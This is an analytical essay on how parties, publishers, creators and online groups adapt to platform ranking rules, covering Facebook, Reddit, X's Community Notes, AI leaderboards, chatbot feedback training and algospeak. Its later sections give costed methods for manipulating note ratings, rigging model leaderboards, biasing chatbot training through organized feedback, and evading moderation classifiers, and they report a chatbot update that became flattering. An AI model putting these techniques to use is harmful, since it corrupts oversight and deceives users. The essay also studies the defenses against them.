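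Political parties described similar pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. The team explicitly attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but said "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

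These statements are good evidence of motive, which outsiders usually find hard to establish, because the parties had a rough idea of the rule and said they had changed their behavior in response. The statements are much weaker evidence of how much the parties changed. The Polish figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own output, and it reached the public through a Facebook report and then a newspaper. Parties can also blame an algorithm for attacks they would have made anyway, although admitting to being 80% negative does not make a party look good.

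Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that in Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political issues rose 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017. The finding does not settle whether Facebook's change contributed, because the period began before the change and the conflict itself could explain much of the increase.

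Groups also disagreed about what the rule was. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, thought "healthy" was a euphemism for reducing the spread of conservative posts and videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse since mid-2017, months before Zuckerberg's announcement. A campaign that believed this might complain to Facebook, as Parscale and other Republicans did in June 2018, rather than rewrite its posts.

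### The proposed fixes

Facebook's staff traced much of the trouble to reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the ranking formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that other people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

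Early tests showed that weakening this component for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had adopted comments and shares as a measure of worthwhile contact between people, and it was now protecting those numbers despite evidence that ranking for them helped spread false content.

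In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He also said people would find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The parties had made a much narrower claim, that the ranking had changed their posts.

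Facebook's partial change in 2020 offered a chance to test that claim. If the reward for downstream comments had made parties more negative, they should have become somewhat less negative after Facebook reduced that reward for civic content. Hagey and Horwitz do not report checking whether this happened.

### Did the feed change or the posts?

Angry posts can become more prominent because a feed shows the same posts more often, or because groups write more of them. Most of the data on the 2018 change are about how people engaged with posts, which depends on both.

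In a study of more than a thousand local American parties, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that engagement with Republican pages rose sharply toward the end of 2018. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, gives the number of times people shared the parties' posts:

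| First half of | Democratic posts | Republican posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 222,297 | 150,862 |
| 2019 | 800,659 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts rose to 3.6 times their earlier level and shares of Republican posts to 11 times. If Facebook meant to hold conservatives back, as Parscale claimed, it did not succeed with these pages. Democrats posted more often in the first half of 2019, so the number of posts cannot explain the Republican lead. Reuning and colleagues did not measure whether the posts had become angrier, so Republicans may have written posts that suited the new rule better, or the feed may have shown the same kind of post to more people.

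Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the study's conclusion "implausible". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the company argued that the change had reduced public content of this kind and that the trends matched a divisive election cycle. The timing gives Meta's explanation some support, since the jump came months after the January announcement and close to the midterm elections. But the parties' Twitter accounts showed no such jump, and the Republican lead on Facebook was still large well into 2019. Because the researchers could not see the algorithm, they say only that it may have been the cause.

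In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used data from Meta to analyze engagement with news in the United States from 2017 to 2019, broken down by users' political leaning. The 2018 change made people more likely to encounter news through others who shared their views. Shaw estimates that each 1% increase in this exposure widened the engagement advantage of unreliable articles over reliable ones by 0.41%. It also raised the average divisiveness of shared articles by only 0.05%, though this result depends on a language model's scores for divisiveness.

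Shaw attributes this to users' concern for their reputation. People more readily share an article that favors their side when they expect approval and little scrutiny. This could have happened without publishers changing anything, although a publisher watching its numbers would have seen a greater reward for unreliable and divisive articles.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) comes closer to measuring what pages produced. The researchers collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, sampled a tenth of these, and used a language model to classify about 187 million posts as political or not. They projected earlier trends forward to estimate what would have happened without the 2018 change. The number of political posts hardly changed, but their share of all posts was 15.5% higher than projected over the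 first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so the study's average share of 18% would rise to about 21% and 22% respectively.

Zaman and colleagues interpret this as the feed filtering out nonpolitical posts that attracted little engagement. But their data cover what pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, and a ranking change cannot delete posts. If the estimate is right, nonpolitical posting must have fallen below the projected level. The shortfall would be about 16% in the first year if the political share would otherwise have been 18%. Pages about hobbies or shopping may have posted less because Facebook showed their posts to fewer people. That would be a response by publishers, though a different one from the Polish party's, and it would have raised the political share of posts without anyone writing more about politics.

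It is also hard to separate the effect of the 2018 change from that of other events, because the estimate covers a four-year window that includes the pandemic, the 2020 election and a later change to political content. The researchers call their results directional evidence rather than precise effects. They measured whether political posts leaned left or right, but not whether the posts were positive or negative. None of these studies therefore tests the Polish team's claim directly. A direct test would need to compare the tone of a party's Facebook posts with that of its other material, such as leaflets or speeches, before and after the change.

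### News organizations that kept posting

Facebook later made a change that hurt news publishers far more. In February 2021 it announced plans to show people less news and political content, and it extended the policy to all users by July 2022. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied 5.2 million posts by 40 national American news organizations in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. Average reactions fell 78%, from about 2,400 per post in the year before March 2021 to about 520 in the second half of 2023 and early 2024. Over the same period, reactions to 21 pages for restaurants, shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies rose 78%.

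The news organizations kept posting at a broadly stable rate, and some posted more. Their weekly number of posts had almost no correlation with their weekly number of reactions. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, average reactions nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained, perhaps because of the new rules or the contentious start of Trump's second term.

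Zaman and colleagues' data also suggest that pages changed little in response to the demotion. They estimate that the demotion reduced the number of political posts by about half a percent and had no significant effect on the overall political share, though their breakdown by age and ethnicity shows declines for most groups.

A group can adapt without changing how often it posts. If the Polish party kept posting ten times a day but went from five negative posts to eight, a count of its posts would show no change. Talaga and colleagues did not study whether the headlines became angrier or the subjects lighter. Their study does show that these publishers neither gave up on Facebook nor tried to make up for the lost reach by posting far more.

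### Why some groups adapt and others do not

The two changes also created different incentives, because demoting a whole category leaves the choice between posts in that category much as it was. Suppose a calm news post normally gets 100 reactions and an angry one gets 150. If Facebook demotes all news by 78%, they get 22 and 33. The angry post still does 50% better, so the publisher has no new reason to prefer it. But if Facebook starts to reward comments, the calm post might get 80 and the angry one 300. A publisher that used to think the extra 50 reactions weren't worth the damage to its reputation may then change its mind.

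A news organization could avoid the demotion by posting something other than news, but it would give up most of what it has to offer. Continuing to post news takes little extra work because the organization has already written the articles for its own website. A party's social media team can attack its opponents more often without a similar sacrifice, and it sees within hours how each post has done.

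Groups also differ in how much they depend on the feed. Traffic to a subset of the 40 news organizations' websites remained fairly stable while their Facebook reactions collapsed, so they could wait. Facebook had been the main source of visitors for Topix, a site known for local community forums. Topix lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and another company bought it the next year. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that the 2018 change finally convinced them not to rely on Facebook for traffic. Some publishers respond to a new rule by reducing their dependence on the platform, which is easy to miss in a study of posts on that platform. Talaga and colleagues warn that smaller, local or newer outlets may respond differently from the large ones they studied.

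### Creators and payment rules

The incentive to follow a platform's rules is easier to see when the platform pays people for their posts. In February 2023, TikTok announced a program that paid creators only for videos longer than one minute. The rules took effect in the United States and other countries on May 3. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change.

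The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but the comparison has no control group, and long videos may have been growing more common anyway. The share of videos about conspiracy theories stayed stable, so creators apparently changed the length of their videos, which the rule specified, more than the subject. The count does not show whether the longer videos were better or just padded.

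The evidence from X, formerly Twitter, is more recent but mostly anecdotal. In July 2023 X began to pay posters based on how many views their posts received. For *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Robby Lefkowitz, who has made almost $80,000 from X under the name Murray Hill Guy. He posts mostly about dating and often asks his followers to comment on a woman's appearance. He told Roytburg that "any engagement is good" and that he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to be more provocative. He once attached a stranger's photo to a story he had made up.

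Lefkowitz and other creators said the payments had helped change what appeared on the timeline but had not created their urge to post. They were describing a system that paid them, and nobody has compared their posts with what they would have written for free. Roytburg also found creators who earned good money with less controversy.

X tried several times to stop paying for posts it did not want. In April 2026 it cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repackage other people's material. TechBriefly's *X reduces payments to clickbait aggregators by 60* (2026) describes one poster who had earned $55,000 a year and admitted to using clickbait. Another account, PoliMath, complained that X had wrongly classed it as an aggregator and that its payments had fallen. By July X was using its AI system, Grok, to find accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from the payment program,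 according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026).

In September 2026 X replaced its revenue-sharing program. The new program pays for unique views by Premium subscribers on the Home timeline, so a person who opens a post ten times counts once, and a fake account counts only if it has a paid subscription. Posts must also be original, which X defines as reflecting "your own voice, perspective, expertise, or creativity" (quoted in Tubefilter, *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content*, 2026). An invented story about a stranger could meet that definition. X approved Lefkowitz for the program on the first day. It also excludes copied posts, requests for engagement and anything "potentially harmful", so the effect on provocative posters will depend on how strictly it enforces those rules.

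## Coordinated voting, rating and reporting

Publishers and parties adapt to a feed by changing their posts and waiting for other people to react. A group can also supply the reaction itself by having its members vote, rate or report together. This works best where a site only adds up the votes, because most people who see a post never vote on it.

Suppose 100,000 people see a post and 1% of them vote, 500 up and 500 down. If a group sends 300 more people to vote it up, the post has 800 votes up and 500 down. The group is equal to only 0.3% of the readership, but it casts 23% of the votes and raises the post's approval from 50% to 62%. The result mostly reflects who chose to vote, even though the site meant to measure what its readers think.

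Timing can add to the effect. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) tracked posts on r/popular, a feed of posts from across the discussion site Reddit, and found that recent activity especially affected a post's rank. Three hundred people who vote within an hour will therefore probably achieve more than 300 who vote over a week. The study also found that undesired comments did little to move a post up but slowed its fall, so people who join a thread in large numbers to attack a post may be helping to keep it visible.

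Reports are easier to manipulate than votes in one respect, because readers who see nothing wrong with a post have no button for saying so. If a site hides any post that gets 50 reports, then 50 people can hide it, even if 100,000 others had no objection. The site can have a moderator judge the post instead of counting the reports, but many false reports still take up the moderator's time, and moderators make mistakes when they are tired.

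### Pinned posts on Reddit

Reddit's r/all page lists the most popular posts from all of the site's communities, which are called subreddits. In 2016 r/The_Donald, an unofficial subreddit for Donald Trump's supporters, repeatedly filled that page with its posts. In June Reddit changed the ranking so that the more often a community appeared in r/all, the more the site demoted its posts. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the community's behavior had not necessarily prompted the change but had "hastened its deployment", according to ATTN's *Reddit Attempts to Stop the Trump Meme Brigade* (2016). A post that many people took as a taunt about the new ranking still reached r/all, getting more than 8,200 upvotes in two hours.

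Reddit lets moderators pin a post to the top of their subreddit, mainly for announcements. Moderators of r/The_Donald used pinning to concentrate votes on posts they wanted to spread, and members upvoted those posts in large numbers. In November 2016 Huffman announced that the community's pinned posts would no longer appear in r/all, because the feature "was not meant to circumvent organic voting", as Gizmodo's *Reddit Vows to Police Its ‘Most Toxic Users’* reports. The Daily Herald presents this as a second attempt to solve the problem that the summer's change had addressed. It is unclear whether the moderators started pinning posts this way in response to the first change or had done it all along.

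The June rule penalized communities for being popular, so it also affected those that hadn't organized their votes. The November rule instead removed most of the value of the signal that thousands of people used to decide which post to vote for, without changing the votes themselves.

Members discussed their next move the same day in a chat channel that Gizmodo followed. One conceded that they would now have to reach the front page "organically". Some called for brigading, which Reddit's rules and the channel's own rules prohibited. Others suggested starting a second Trump subreddit or getting their material into other communities. The article appeared too soon to show whether anyone carried out these proposals.

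The group's best-documented move was a later response to a different kind of rule. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) reports that Reddit quarantined the community in June 2019 over violent comments. Its moderators then built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it in pinned posts, which still reached members. People kept using the subreddit until February 2020, when Reddit removed several moderators and imposed restrictions that stopped members from taking part. Most of the activity then moved to the new site. Members had talked about leaving since 2017, so the restrictions probably affected when they left more than whether they left.

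### False reports

In December 2021, Meta reported that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass false reporting. The people behind it had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government to try to get them removed from Facebook. They used many authentic accounts as well as duplicates, so a check for fake accounts would have missed part of the campaign.

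A platform can give less weight to people whose earlier reports were wrong. This helps against someone who reports everything, but does little against a group whose members report honestly most of the time and lie about a few targets. X's fact-checking system has such a filter, and simulations of that system show how it can fail.

### Ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking is meant to solve the turnout problem by giving more weight to approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is X's Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note publicly only if its score is high enough. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

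Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation at the core of X's version, which predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The terms have these meanings:

- μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- iᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
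- fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's, each expressed as a position on a single scale. On X the scale mostly corresponds to political orientation. The product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the consensus score.

The system chooses these numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, points out that the penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). If only one political side likes a note, the system could attribute this to the note's helpfulness or to its viewpoint, and the second explanation carries a smaller penalty. To qualify for display, a note needs an iₙ of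 at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass several further checks.

### A small example

If we already know the raters' values, we can score a note by fitting a line to its ratings. Selvam and colleagues set μ and iᵤ to 0.17 each for such calculations. Subtracting both from each rating leaves 0.66 for a helpful rating and −0.34 for an unhelpful one. We plot each rating as a point, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the remainder on the vertical axis, and draw the line that fits the points best. Its slope is fₙ, and its height where the viewpoint is zero is iₙ.

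The table applies this to invented notes. Every rater is at either −0.5 or +0.5, and the last column uses the penalties in X's current settings.

| Note | Helpful ratings from −0.5 | Helpful ratings from +0.5 | Share helpful | Score without penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Divisive, after a campaign | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 91% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
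| Liked on both sides | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Adding 90 supporters from one side does not change the unpenalized score. The line already passed through the point where their ratings fall, so the ratings are further evidence that people at −0.5 like the note but give no information about anyone else. The score in the last column rises to 0.19 because the penalties flatten the line slightly, and even 1,000 supporters at −0.5 would raise it only to about 0.20. A simple count would rank the campaign's note above the one liked on both sides, but only the note liked on both sides passes 0.40.

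The penalties also make the threshold a test of volume. For a note with balanced support, Laprevotte shows that

iₙ = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97),

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average remainder, 0.46 for the third note. This is as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 80% support on both sides, a note needs 60 ratings to reach 0.40. If everyone likes it, it needs 14.

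This protects the system against a few friends who rate a new note within minutes, but it also holds back many good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that met the other main conditions in a partial rebuild of X's scorer. About a third had ratings that were favorable enough for display but too few in number. Many will never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this position received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

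A rating can also move a note's score in an unexpected direction. Laprevotte points out that a favorable rating from someone on the note's own side can lower the score, and Selvam and colleagues find that an unfavorable rating can occasionally raise it. Both happen because a new rating can change the line's slope as well as its height.

### Keeping notes hidden

A group can also benefit from suppressing notes that correct its own posts. In March 2025, an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note disputing this reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost that status, according to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025).

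The reporters found at least twenty other occasions when this channel or another, The General, asked subscribers to rate down notes under their posts. This is solid evidence of attempted brigading, but it does not prove that the campaign caused X to stop displaying the Kennedy note. Any note that X displays attracts new raters, and some of them may dislike it without prompting. Also, only subscribers who had signed up as Community Notes contributors could rate the note.

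Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this uncertainty by simulating raters whose motives they knew. They ran X's published code on invented data sets with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, matched to the pattern of ratings on X. Some raters were honest except when a note was good enough to publish and on the side they wanted to silence, in which case they rated it as though it were bad.

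When this coordinated group made up about 20% of raters, the system suppressed every helpful note that the group targeted. It published about 1% of all notes on the targeted side, down from about 20%. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. Smaller groups were enough when honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate according to their side. Depending on these conditions, it took between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

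The simulation also included saboteurs who acted independently and rated down every helpful note they saw, whichever side it favored. If about 12% of raters did this, they could stop the system from publishing any helpful notes. This took fewer raters than the coordinated group needed, but it also blocked notes that favored the saboteurs' own side.

X's filter for bad raters removes anyone whose ratings agree with the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, it caught most of the independent saboteurs while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they began to change the decisions, so their ratings agreed with those decisions often enough to pass the filter. Judging raters by their agreement with the consensus generally has this problem, because a large enough group helps set the consensus.

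One sign of coordinated suppression is that one side's published notes become scarce. But Truong and colleagues warn that the system also becomes less accurate at estimating which side a note is on, so a platform would need a way to sort notes by side that doesn't depend on the system.

A real group can concentrate on one note, whereas the simulation spread the dishonest raters across all of them. Such a group may therefore need far less than a fifth of all raters, which would be about 230,000 of the 1.15 million in X's data from June 2025 and seems impossible to recruit. Laprevotte simulated concentrated rating in the partial rebuild of X's scorer by adding one rating from each of a few established accounts to notes. The test targeted 10,000 published notes for suppression and 10,000 pending notes for promotion.

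| Coordinated accounts, at most | Published notes suppressed | Pending notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

Suppression is much easier because many published notes barely qualify. In another version of the rebuild, the median score of the notes X had published was 0.416, only slightly above the cutoff of 0.40. A pending note may be far below the cutoff and also short of ratings. The rebuild leaves out several of X's safeguards, so the percentages are probably too high for the real system, but the gap between the two columns is large enough to take seriously. X has some protection against suppression, since in some cases a displayed note must fall below 0.39 before it disappears, and X locks a note's status after two weeks.

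### Manufactured agreement

Getting a bad note displayed is harder, since a group needs apparent support from both sides. But the system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group that controls many accounts can make them look like people who disagree. Selvam and colleagues tested how far this weakness extends. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author is a former xAI intern. They know the system well, but the company has an interest in how its safeguards appear. They ran all their tests offline.

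The researchers first simulated 100 controlled accounts and found that the accounts could occupy positions from −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. They then took real notes from January 2025 that were less than two weeks old and calculated how many more ratings would bring each one up to 0.40.

Among notes with below-median scores (under 0.24), up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten ratings to pass if the accounts could take any position from −1 to 1. The figure fell to 7.0% for the narrower range that the simulated accounts had reached. In the bottom quarter of scores, no more than 1.0% of notes could pass with fewer than ten ratings, and none of the notes bad enough for X to label as not helpful could.

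Of all the notes below the display threshold, 27% to 32% could pass it. This larger figure includes many notes just under 0.40, some of which are good and only need more ratings. The below-median figure is therefore a better guide to how often a group could get a poor note displayed, although a low score is only a proxy for poor quality.

### The cost of one note

Selvam and colleagues turn these results into an estimate of manipulation cost, meaning what a group must spend to change a system's decision. For a single note the cost is

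C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v.

Here n_v is the number of ratings needed, n_a is the number of accounts needed for each rating, c_a is the cost of keeping an account for a month, c_v is the cost of casting a rating, and c_m is the cost of preparation. Preparation costs almost nothing, partly because X publishes its code and data. Contributors must verify a phone number, and a cheap prepaid plan costs about $3 a month. Ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage costs about 5 cents. With ten ratings from ten accounts, the total is

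$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50.

Nearly all of this cost is for phone service. The estimate includes only one month of service, but an account must be at least six months old before it can rate notes. A group that started from nothing and paid for phone service throughout would spend about $180, and would have to create the accounts six months before using them. But it could reuse the accounts. If ten accounts promoted 20 notes in a month, the cost would be $30 for the accounts and $10 for the ratings, or $2 per note.

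Raising the price of each account would also keep out honest volunteers, and demanding more ratings would delay good notes. Selvam and colleagues therefore prefer to increase n_a. If only a random 1% of eligible people could rate each note, an operator would need about 100 accounts for every one that happened to be in the sample. Ten ratings would take about 1,000 accounts, and the cost would rise to

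$0 + (10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50.

An honest contributor would face no extra burden. The operator can't solve the problem by choosing accounts more cleverly either, because the platform draws the sample.

X deployed a milder version that still lets contributors rate whatever notes they like. X also calculates a second score using only the ratings it asked contributors to give. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X does not display the note. The hundredfold increase applies to the hypothetical 1% sample and does not measure the effect of X's filter.

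As Selvam and colleagues describe it, this filter can keep a note from appearing but cannot restore one that a group has suppressed. It therefore addresses attempts to promote a note, which take more resources than attempts to suppress one. The same solicited ratings could in principle help against suppression if X also used them to flag notes that scored well in the sample but badly overall.

The $30.50 estimate accounts for the core equation but not X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires more ratings for notes that then score too low. Finally, it requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. The first two safeguards make it risky to reuse accounts, so the $2 figure is probably far too low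 for a sustained campaign. The third adds little, since a group that can imitate both sides already meets it. Publicity also works against the group, because a bad note that is displayed attracts honest raters who may vote it back down.

Changing the scoring rule can shift the problem from one attack to the other. Laprevotte proposes that X display an additional note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes X has already published. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side, and the note must still qualify after adding one hypothetical hostile rating of the greatest possible weight. Among 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 to those X displayed. Raters X had sampled at random judged the added notes about as favorably as the notes that only X's system published.

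In Laprevotte's simulations, combining this rule with X's core scorer gave notes a second way to qualify, which made both deserving and undeserving notes harder to keep out. The share of published notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4% to 5.6%, but the share of pending notes that five accounts could promote rose from 4.0% to 17.7%. A stricter version of the rule narrowed this gap but added only 19,927 notes.

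### Leaderboards for AI models

Votes also decide how some public leaderboards rank AI models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Such a site can turn the results into ratings with a formula like the one used for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Suppose a model has won 1,000 of its 2,000 contests against opponents rated 1,400, which gives it a rating of 1,400 as well. If a group adds 100 votes in its favor, its share of wins rises to 52.4% and its rating to about 1,417. Where neighboring models are five points apart, it moves up three places, although the group supplied less than 5% of the votes.

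Chatbot Arena's main protection is to hide the models' names until people have voted, since supporters cannot favor a model they don't recognize. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang and colleagues could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline simulation of the site without added defenses, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. They then worked with the site's developers on countermeasures. Selvam and colleagues cite this paper and a study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that strategic voting can inflate a model's rank.

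Bridging would be difficult to apply to a leaderboard because it depends on a long record of each person's ratings, and someone who visits once has none. The divisions between voters may also be less useful. One scale is enough for Community Notes because politics explains so much of the disagreement, and Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more scales could lead the system to bridge differences in taste, such as a liking for humor. People who compare chatbots may disagree mostly about taste. A random check would be easier to apply. A leaderboard could invite a random sample of users to vote and compare their ranking with the one from volunteers, though it would first have to know that the users were separate people.

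### Feedback that trains chatbots

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can use these ratings in training. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on these ratings had probably contributed. Nobody had organized those users, who seem to have pushed the model toward flattery because people tend to like agreeable answers.

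An organized group would have the greatest influence on subjects that few other people rate. If a company collects 10 million ratings and only 200 concern a local candidate, a group that adds 300 more supplies 60% of the ratings on that candidate but only 0.003% of the total. Small groups succeeded with rare marks in the résumé experiments, but those researchers could insert their examples directly into the training data. A company may discard most of its feedback, combine it with other signals or use it only to measure satisfaction.

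Manipulated feedback would also be harder for outsiders to notice than a manipulated leaderboard. Anyone can see a sudden jump in a public ranking, and rival companies have good reason to complain about it. The effect of feedback appears only when the company releases a retrained model, mixed with the effects of everything else it changed. The company could test for manipulation by training two versions of a model, one with all the feedback and one with feedback from a random sample of established users. It could then compare their answers on the subjects where unusually few accounts had supplied the ratings.

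## How communities evade automated moderation

A community whose posts break a platform's rules wants its members to understand those posts and the moderation classifier to miss them. Anyone can fool a classifier by disguising a post heavily enough, but then hardly anyone will understand it. A community that evades moderation therefore loses some of its readers, and how many it loses depends on how well those readers know one another.

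### The cost of disguise

Algospeak is language that people alter to evade moderation software while keeping it understandable to readers. For example, TikTok users write "unalive" in place of "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) distinguishes algospeak, which is meant to keep out only machines, from traditional codes that keep out other people.

They describe the trade-off with two curves. U(d) is the share of the audience that understands a post with d changes, and D(d) is the chance that the classifier catches it. The sender does best with the d that maximizes

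U(d) · (1 − D(d)).

Understanding falls along an S-shaped curve,

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where β is the amount of disguise at which half the audience is lost, and α is how steeply understanding falls around that point. People who share jokes, history and vocabulary have a higher β.

The table applies this to an invented post. The classifier misses it half the time once it contains three disguised words. Half of all strangers are lost at two disguised words and half of the community's members at five. (All three curves have an α of 2.)

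| Disguised words | Classifier misses the post | Strangers who understand | Members who understand | Strangers reached | Members reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 98% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 88% | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 100% | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% | 98% | 6% | 49% |
| 4 | 88% | 2% | 88% | 2% | 78% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% | 49% |

The post can reach 78% of members but at most 6% of outsiders. Members of a close community can therefore keep talking to each other after the community has lost most of its power to persuade outsiders. For a platform that mainly wants to protect the general public, a classifier can be useful even if it misses most of what the community posts.

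Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off between evading detection and remaining understandable, using 20 false statements about COVID-19. They disguised each statement with seven methods at five levels, which gave 700 versions. They then tested whether seven language models could recognize the misinformation and, separately, recover the original words. More disguise significantly reduced detection in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and recovery of the original words in 33.

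Simple respellings did little to hide a statement, and the models could usually still read it. Code words were better at evading detection, though it took about two to four per statement, depending on the model, before half the statements escaped. One code word was usually enough to stop the models from recovering the original statement, so they often flagged statements they could not decode.

That order might be different for real people. The models had no history with the sender and had to recover almost the exact words, whereas members of a community may have used the same code for years. The experiment supports the idea of a trade-off but does not measure how much disguise any human audience will tolerate.

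### Instagram's hashtag restrictions

Around April 2012, Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Twitter did not restrict the same tags, so it can serve as a comparison. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 2.4 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014. Every post contained at least one of 17 tags that Instagram had restricted or one of their 672 respellings.

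Respelled tags appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of the tweets. After the restrictions, their share rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram, while the 3.4-point change on Twitter was not statistically significant. The Instagram respellings also became less like the original tags over time. Of the 608 tweets with a respelled tag, only 23 had one that differed from the original by more than one character.

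The comparison makes it unlikely that a general fashion for odd spellings caused the rise on Instagram. The Twitter sample is small, but based on the reported test, the true change there was very probably less than 8 points in either direction.

The gap between 51.9% and 15.0% is weaker evidence than the rise. Instagram had blocked searches for many of the original tags, so the researchers had to find posts through other tags. They probably missed some posts that used only an original tag, which would make respellings look more common than they were. This affects the rise less, because they collected the posts from before and after the restrictions in the same way, in late 2014.

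The two platforms also had different users. Instagram released its first Android app in the same month as the restrictions, and the app brought in many new people. Newcomers to the eating-disorder community used respelled tags more than established members did. Individual members tended to return to standard spellings over time, even as the community as a whole moved away from them. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove they belonged. Some may also have been banned members returning with new accounts.

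Newcomers evidently learned the altered hashtag spellings quickly, so the spellings did little to close the community off. Posts with more heavily altered tags even got slightly more likes, though no more comments. A respelled hashtag is unusually easy for readers to see through because the photograph and the other tags still show what the post is about.

### The content under the new tags

*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined what people posted after Instagram restricted tags related to eating disorders. Posts with respelled tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

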